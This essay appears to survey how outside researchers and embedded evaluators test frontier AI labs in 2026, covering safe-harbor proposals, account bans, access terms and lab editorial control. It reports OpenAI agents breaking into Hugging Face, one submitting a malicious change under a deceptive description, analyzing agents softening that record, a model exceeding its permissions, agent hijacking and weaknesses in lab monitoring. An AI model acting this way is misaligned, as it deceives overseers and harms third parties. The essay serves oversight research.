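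In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that one of its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates this risk "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released both models. The card's summary attaches no number to "low" or "very low", so it's unclear how a reader should interpret the difference.

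OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because the company gave up a product. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October 2026 release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Outsiders could not have found this problem because they did not have the model. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by only weeks, but a lab that cared only about sales would have released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway.

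These examples show that labs don't hide everything that hurts them. They can't show how much goes unreported, because they include only what labs chose to disclose. OpenAI also made its decision during a summer of public incidents, when another accident would have been very damaging. Labs may face different pressures when they are not under public scrutiny.

Financial incentives will keep discouraging labs from finding and reporting flaws in their models. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and, on 10 November, the start of presentations to investors ahead of the company's first public sale of shares. From then on, a card that reports a serious flaw could also affect the share price. Legal penalties for misleading investors might make outright falsehoods rarer, but they give companies no reason to look for problems.

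### Do labs see mainly the risks they can control?

Shevlane's thesis offers an explanation for the gaps that doesn't involve concealment. He compared the staged release of GPT-2, the API for GPT-3, and the ethics rules that AI conferences introduced for papers. He found that people mostly started from what they could control and observe, then settled on risks that suited those tools, rather than identifying a risk first and looking for a way to control it.

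OpenAI could decide when to publish each version of GPT-2, so it studied what people might write with the next one. Some of its staff worried much more about future AI that could threaten humanity, but this worry played no part in the release decisions. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let it watch customers and cut them off. It learned a lot about misuse by customers, but the API did little to stop other people from learning how to build such a model.

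Conference organizers had the weakest tools, because they could ask authors to revise a paper but hardly dared to reject one for being dangerous. Shevlane describes how, late in the process at NeurIPS, a leading conference, somebody searched the accepted papers for the word "surveillance". This let the organizers influence how authors wrote about surveillance, but much AI research helps to build surveillance systems without mentioning them.

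Shevlane thinks all three arrangements looked principled to the people involved because they left out whatever they couldn't handle. None seriously addressed the slow growth of abilities across the whole field, which he thinks may be the most dangerous thing about AI research. He suggests that delaying all of a lab's papers by a year might seem arbitrary but still do more to address that danger than weighing each paper carefully.

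The Opus 5.5 card fits this account fairly well, since much of it concerns things that Anthropic can adjust, such as refusals, filters and who gets which version. It includes tests on mental health, but these can only score the model's replies. They can't measure what happens to a lonely person after a year of daily conversations, and no setting on the model corresponds to that outcome.

Shevlane's three cases, however, don't rule out the more mundane explanation that people study what is easy to measure. Tools of control can also reveal unexpected risks. While monitoring GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that users of a storytelling app were producing sexual stories about children, and it added this to the kinds of misuse it considered. Shevlane took a job at DeepMind in 2022, after finishing his draft, and his proposed remedy would give companies a larger role in AI research. He acknowledged that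 companies might not deserve to be trusted with that role.

Labs have also begun to study more kinds of risk since he wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic now assess whether their models could speed up AI research, a risk that played no part in the GPT-2 decisions. They also have more ways to respond, such as pausing training or limiting their own employees' use of a model, so it's hard to tell whether they became concerned about the risk before or after they had ways to control it. In July 2026 the order was clear. OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems only after its agents attacked another company.

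## What can researchers do without the lab's permission?

Most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and products anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Researchers who work this way don't have to convince a lab that their question is worth asking. They can study a risk that the lab has no tool to control and publish without showing the lab a draft. But unless they have the model's weights, they need the lab to keep letting them use the model.

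Through a public interface, a researcher can try thousands of prompts, compare models and languages, and check what a lab claims about refusals. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that by early 2024 outsiders had found that safeguards worked less well in languages that are rare online, and that customers could use labs' own fine-tuning services to remove safeguards in ways that were hard to detect. The Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker reports that Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had worked on attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data, and others that extracted part of a commercial model.

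Researchers who download a model's weights don't risk losing an account, and this influences which models they test. Longpre and colleagues found that most uninvited testing in early 2024 focused on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, and OpenAI's models, which had many users and rules that OpenAI often didn't enforce. A lab that keeps its weights private and strictly enforces its rules may therefore face less scrutiny, whatever the quality of its models.

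### Three recent findings

In 2025 a Kenyan team criticized HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle medical questions, using only OpenAI's published documentation and some official clinical guidelines. They said HealthBench relied on expert opinion over stronger forms of evidence, paid too little attention to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The team proposed a replacement but didn't run it, so nobody knows how much the models' scores would change.

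Also in 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Adan and colleagues note that standard safety tests rarely check for such differences between languages.

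The most consequential finding came from Amazon researchers, who discovered a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the US government then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic shut Fable 5 down until it had added new safeguards. Anthropic had released the model with this weakness, so its own testers had either missed or underrated it. But Amazon is not a typical outsider, since it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. A graduate student with the same result would probably have had more trouble getting anyone to act on it.

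### Bans, changing models and cost

Anyone who tests a safeguard has to ask for something the model should refuse, and labs' terms of service usually forbid such requests. In early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research, according to Longpre and colleagues. The companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue.

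Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image company Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had helped show that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly and without warning. The company gave no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the people involved, so readers can't check them. It also leaves out researchers who gave up on their work, so it may understate the problem.

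A more recent case shows how little a banned user may learn about the reason for a ban. In October 2026 the security researcher log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been writing about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit flaws. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, according to the Vietnamese article *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*. This is one person's account, and log4j was not studying ChatGPT.

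The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Some researchers choose milder tests, such as testing text rather than images, because a shocking result seems more likely to get them banned. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some worry about their chances of being hired by the labs.

Even researchers with secure accounts may not know what they are measuring. Suppose a researcher gets 40 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts in March and 10 in April. The lab may have retrained the model or tightened a separate filter, but the researcher can't tell which from the answers alone.

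Quotas and prices limit how many prompts researchers can send, and some researchers pay more than others for the same work. Models need more computing to produce useful text in less common languages. Labs also charge in dollars, so a study becomes more expensive when the local currency falls. The African research community Masakhane built AfroBench, a set of tests covering 64 African languages, and then made a smaller version that costs less to run.

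### The gap in computing power

According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, universities' share of the notable models that used the most computing power for their time fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with industry members reported using hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

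University researchers increasingly study models that companies release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Companies thus influence what gets studied by choosing what to release. These figures end in 2022, and the gap between companies and universities in training large models has probably widened since.

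Testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition. A team in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to train a model that reads fetal ultrasound scans and test it on scans from five African countries. Hospitals in those countries supplied the scans but had no part in the analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the study rather than hardware. These models were small, however, and running one of the largest open-weight language models still requires expensive equipment.

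### What researcher access programs offer

Several companies give researchers free use of their models or computers. Adan and colleagues compared the public terms as of December 2025.

| Program | How long access lasts | Rules on publishing results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | One project, with no stated duration. Researchers must reapply, and OpenAI decides | Not disclosed, but the usage policy applies |
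| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | One project, then researchers must reapply | Not disclosed, but the usage policy applies |
| Google's research credits and Gemma academic program | Credits expire each cycle, and researchers compete for more | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft's Azure credits | The length of the agreement, then researchers must reapply | Not disclosed |

The usage policy matters most to people who study misuse. Free credits pay for prompts, but they don't by themselves allow prompts that the policy forbids. Researchers also can't tell from the public terms whether they may publish an embarrassing result. Because access ends with the project, a team may be unable to repeat its tests on the next model. IrokoBench, another set of tests for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support.

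Applicants may never hear back. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. OpenAI runs a separate network of vetted testers, but it commissions their work itself and uses some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

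### The safe harbor, clause by clause

Longpre and colleagues propose that labs offer a safe harbor, a standing promise to anyone who does research in good faith, instead of approving researchers one at a time. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect them from losing their accounts. The idea follows an earlier proposal for research on social media, where platforms had closed researchers' accounts and sent them legal threats.

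| The lab promises to | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| **Legal:** make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | This US law allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works |
| Treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | This US law allows lawsuits over unauthorized use of a computer |
| Waive terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only | Testing a safeguard usually breaks the terms |
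| Make known that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues | The lab can't stop other people's lawsuits |
| **Technical:** not limit research because it may hurt the company's interests | A lab may want to block a critic |
| Offer an access program with independent, open and prompt review | Labs may favor people they know or ignore applications |
| Offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account | Researchers may not know why they lost access |
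| Restore accounts that it penalized for good-faith research | A mistaken ban can end a project |

In return, researchers test only the systems the promise covers and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They also avoid harming users or disrupting services, and if they come across other people's private data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

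The most important condition is that the lab must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves, which left researchers with little protection when a lab was angry with them.

A lab's promise to protect researchers from account closures and lawsuits has limits even if the lab keeps it. The lab commits only to "all reasonable efforts" to prevent closures, so an automatic system might still close an account and leave the researcher to appeal. The promise also doesn't protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Generating certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception for research.

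A lab that doesn't want to judge every applicant could let universities and nonprofits do so. Each institution would give its researchers access under its own account and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. But a lab could still influence who gets access by choosing only friendly institutions.

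### Why software rules don't quite fit

Security researchers already have much of this protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Many companies have rules for reporting flaws, and some pay rewards, known as bug bounties. But the department's definition covers work on security flaws, and a model that flatters its users or gives biased answers may have no such flaw. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

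Researchers who find a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell. If hundreds of companies have built the model into their products, those companies need to be warned as well as the lab. Carlini, a former professional software security tester, said at a workshop in October 2024 that software testing had settled rules for reporting flaws, but with AI he wrote a paper and put it online.

At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, modeled on the way people report software flaws. It has four main parts:

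- Fuller documentation of each model.
- Automated checks of reported flaws.
- A process for settling disputes.
- A scope that expands as people find new uses for a model.

Ordinary software bug reporting has no close equivalent to the process for disputes. Researchers and developers will usually agree that a program has a flaw if it lets strangers read private files, but a researcher and a lab may agree about what a model wrote on abortion and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

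A software patch can remove a flaw entirely, but Anthropic claims only that the method Amazon found now fails about 99% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through is already public or gives no meaningful help, which is the claim outsiders most need to check. Jacobs reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to assess such weaknesses.

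### What labs have promised so far

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the safe harbor proposal by extending its own protection to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear. Another developer, Cohere, allowed deliberate stress tests as long as researchers reported harmful results immediately. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

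In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them against claims by others, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). These promises match the legal half of the earlier proposal, but they don't include restoring closed accounts. They also apply only to systems that the company owns or controls. A bank that invites people to test its chatbot might therefore be unable to protect them from the lab whose model the chatbot uses.

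When HackerOne launched the standard, OpenAI and Anthropic were still running their own programs. Anthropic's disclosure policy asked researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability, and not to tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. Johnson quotes Anthropic's assurance that it supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The first rule makes sense for a software bug, which one demonstration can prove, but it suits AI research badly because measuring how often a safeguard fails may take thousands of attempts.

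In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at OpenAI but not at Google or Anthropic. By October 2026 users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all appeal, although the companies had published no common deadline for a decision. Users who tried to get around a model's safeguards still risked suspension.

### Would an exemption protect attackers?

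If a lab relaxes its rules for researchers, attackers may pose as researchers. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026, when it blocked several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research. One had asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for altering the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic couldn't tell what the researchers intended, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

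Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor's protection depends on what people do, so anyone who harms others or breaks the disclosure rules loses it, whatever they call themselves. This works well for legal protection, because a court can examine the facts afterwards, but less well for protection against account suspension. If a lab waits to see whether a user is dangerous, its model may already have given them a dangerous answer.

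To reduce the risk of account suspension, they suggest that researchers register in advance, naming their institution, their topic and the rules they expect to break. If a lab's systems flag an unregistered account, the lab can suspend it as usual. If the account is registered, the lab compares its activity with the plan and can contact the institution. An attacker would have to persuade a university to vouch for the work. This requirement would exclude most impostors, but also researchers without an institution, such as Southen.

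The bioweapons case supports the objection less than it seems to. The blocked users were using Claude for biology, not studying Claude itself, so a safe harbor for research on models wouldn't have covered them. They had also hidden their location and purpose, which registration would have forbidden. But the case shows that affiliation isn't enough, because some requests came through a platform that served virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

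Strict terms also deter honest people more than criminals, who can ignore them. The most sensible exemption would probably depend on how dangerous the test is. Labs have little reason to punish uninvited tests of bias, flattery or privacy, but good reason to require registration, or refuse permission, when a successful test would produce usable instructions for a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends safe harbors for people who follow established practices, designed so that they don't leave a gap in liability.

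### Kenya wrote the test but did not run it

An evaluator with permission and free credits isn't necessarily independent. Adan and colleagues distinguish between who decides what to test and how to score it (authority over design) and who controls the computers, data, money and access to models (authority over infrastructure). They also ask on what terms evaluators get access, whether the resources are adequate, and whether evaluators could publish and continue their work without anyone's approval.

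Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in two joint tests by the international network in 2025. In the multilingual test described above, Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore ran the models. In the second, which tested AI agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform, supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. The published records don't show Kenya running a model in either test.

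In the second test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, they disagreed most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring.

Lack of money can't fully explain why there is no record of Kenya running models in these tests, because there is none for Canada either. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may omit some of what participants did. But France, South Korea and Australia, which also helped design the second test without leading it, all ran models.

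Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. They rated projects that controlled only their design as partially independent at most. The two projects they rated highly independent, Sunbird's speech study and a South African study of social media posts, also controlled their infrastructure. This pattern is partly true by definition, because the ratings count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Neither project tested a leading lab's closed model. Another project, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI gave it free credits and employed several of its authors.

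Adan and colleagues recommend several years of access, with each participant running models directly and leading part of the work. For closed models, even this access depends on the lab and its government. In June 2026 the US government effectively barred non-US nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). The government later agreed to restore Fable 5, but in the meantime a researcher in Nairobi could not have tested it even with Anthropic's full support.

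## How independent are the evaluators whom a lab lets in?

Unlike most outside researchers, invited evaluators get access to a model before its release and the lab's help in testing it. In return, they accept the lab's terms. Until 2026, nearly all of them worked from their own offices. They signed a confidentiality agreement and tested a nearly finished model through an API for a few days or weeks.

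METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without its safeguards, along with the model's raw written reasoning, which is far more than a customer gets. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Readers can't tell whether they changed anything, and METR's staff knew while writing that OpenAI's lawyers would read the draft.

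Evaluators often get very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio scaled back its plans to fit, but then got only four days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard called AEF-1. The public knows about the lost day only because SecureBio follows that standard, which calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions.

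Evaluators on these terms can still publish unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic didn't end the relationship. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, published in October and November.

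### Government institutes

Some invited evaluators work for governments. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK's AISI and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them understand the design, and they later attacked the released version.

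OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that invited evaluators found two new flaws in an OpenAI agent. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but the evaluators combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is one of the clearest cases of an invited evaluator finding a serious problem in a released product, although the account comes from OpenAI, which chose to publish it.

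A government institute doesn't need a lab's money, and it can draw on national security expertise that few nonprofits have. But OpenAI entered these agreements voluntarily, so the institutes have no more right to access a model than METR does. An institute also answers to a government with its own plans for the industry. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" (CNBC, 2026) and has signaled that he won't impede the industry's growth.

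Governments may also want to keep their test questions from the lab to prevent cheating. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers have described a set-up in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and that they expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and government evaluations.

### Why evaluators moved into the labs

Testing a model through an API shows how it responds to the evaluator, but almost nothing about how the lab supervises the thousands of tasks its staff give to AI agents, or whether anyone reads the alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need to study these things from inside the lab. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the lab's offices and have about the same access to its internal systems, staff and documents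 as an employee doing similar work. Regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and meat producers on site. Embedding evaluators can also be safer for the lab's secrets, because sensitive material stays on the lab's machines.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic's staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout, according to an unofficial summary by 4o4 AI, *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

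OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, each sent one researcher. Both could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers also found new weaknesses.

The terms of publication were much stricter than the terms of access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's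 word for the fixes.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The best-known embedded assessment took place the same summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three people, two of them METR employees, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and reasoned. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have written their report from a seriously incomplete record.

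Readers on the forum LessWrong praised the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but objected to the terms of the investigation. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could examine only activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been active before and after. One reader complained that the questions did not cover whether the episode was part of a wider pattern or what else the agents might have done in slightly different circumstances.

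The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, to which one reader attributed 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't change the task or the instructions to see whether the model would attack again, which is the usual way to find out why a model did something.

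There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. The analyzing agents sometimes made the behavior look more innocent than it was. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyzing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators caught this error, but they couldn't check everything by hand.

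OpenAI removed nonpublic information from the report before publication. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

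These evaluators were unusually frank about the pressure on them, which came from their own wish to be useful next time rather than from any threat by OpenAI. The report's unfavorable findings, which they reported despite this pressure, therefore deserve more weight than any reassurance in it. The evaluators still chose their own conclusions, and the alternative was OpenAI's account alone, so one LessWrong reader went too far in saying that the report didn't deserve to be called independent at all.

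### What the labs promised, and what they asked for

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were generally supportive.

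OpenAI published four areas that it wants assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle gives labs time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators set their own minimum conditions: broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, Trump and several AI executives signed a one-page voluntary accord that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

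Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

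The labs have secrets to protect, and the details that explain why a model is dangerous may also explain how to build it. The labs discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. These are good reasons to control what information evaluators take out of a lab, but not to control their judgment of what they found.

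On 15 October Anthropic announced terms close to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted text. These details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

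Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators therefore have the least freedom when they are new and have the least reputation, and Anthropic decides when to promote them.

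### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had broken company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was about to finish contracts with outside assessors.

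Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and the two may overlap, since someone could break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something useful. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its staff may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators. Embedded evaluators rely heavily on employees to learn which records exist and which questions nobody has thought to ask.

### The November agreements

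On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organizations. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research and Transluce, which both evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. The table draws mainly on the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from the announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see | Main limits |
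|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions from training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Versions from that run, records of the model's actions and monitoring records | One training run. A broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
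| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

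The amount of work varies widely. Apollo is sending six people for four months, roughly 500 working days in total, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 working days between them. Transluce is starting with a six-week assessment and hopes to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include studying how test results affect decisions to release models.

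Critics said these terms were much weaker than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, an employee with a complaint is unlikely to accept that condition. Korbak said OpenAI had overpromised in September and wanted to retreat quietly.

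Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behavior broadly and analyze incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz says none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

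OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request a company statement about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they would test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that access can include source code, training data and discussions with engineers.

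That is serious access for answering a particular question, but it is less than an employee has. Employees can read messages from other teams and ask a colleague about something odd without going through the company first. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the September promises, but OpenAI's terms improve on its own summer exercise in one respect. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

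### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have given it access and free tokens, the units in which labs charge for a model's use (METR's *Featured Research*). In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. A LessWrong reader noted that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense. That is less than 1% of the new commitments, so METR could now pay such a bill itself.

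A lab's influence over outside evaluators comes mostly from its control of access to unreleased models, which evaluators can't buy. METR has disclosed that its work with such models, and its free access to other models, encourage it to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research center with some lab employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

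Such ties are common because the field is small. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2 and later led policy research there, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, but it does little to reduce the temptation to stay on good terms with a lab.

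Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, will help test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to companies, so the firm could lose sales if its evaluators damaged Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there is no established way to fund it. In the long term, it wants the money to come from a shared pool or from governments.

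Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but also that OpenAI sees it partly as a supplier of useful technology. Goodfire's assignment would be valuable even if nobody regarded it as an outside check.

A shared fund would remove the risk that an evaluator loses income after a critical report, but a lab could still invite someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need independence "financially and otherwise", but non-financial independence has proved harder to arrange.

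### Which terms matter most

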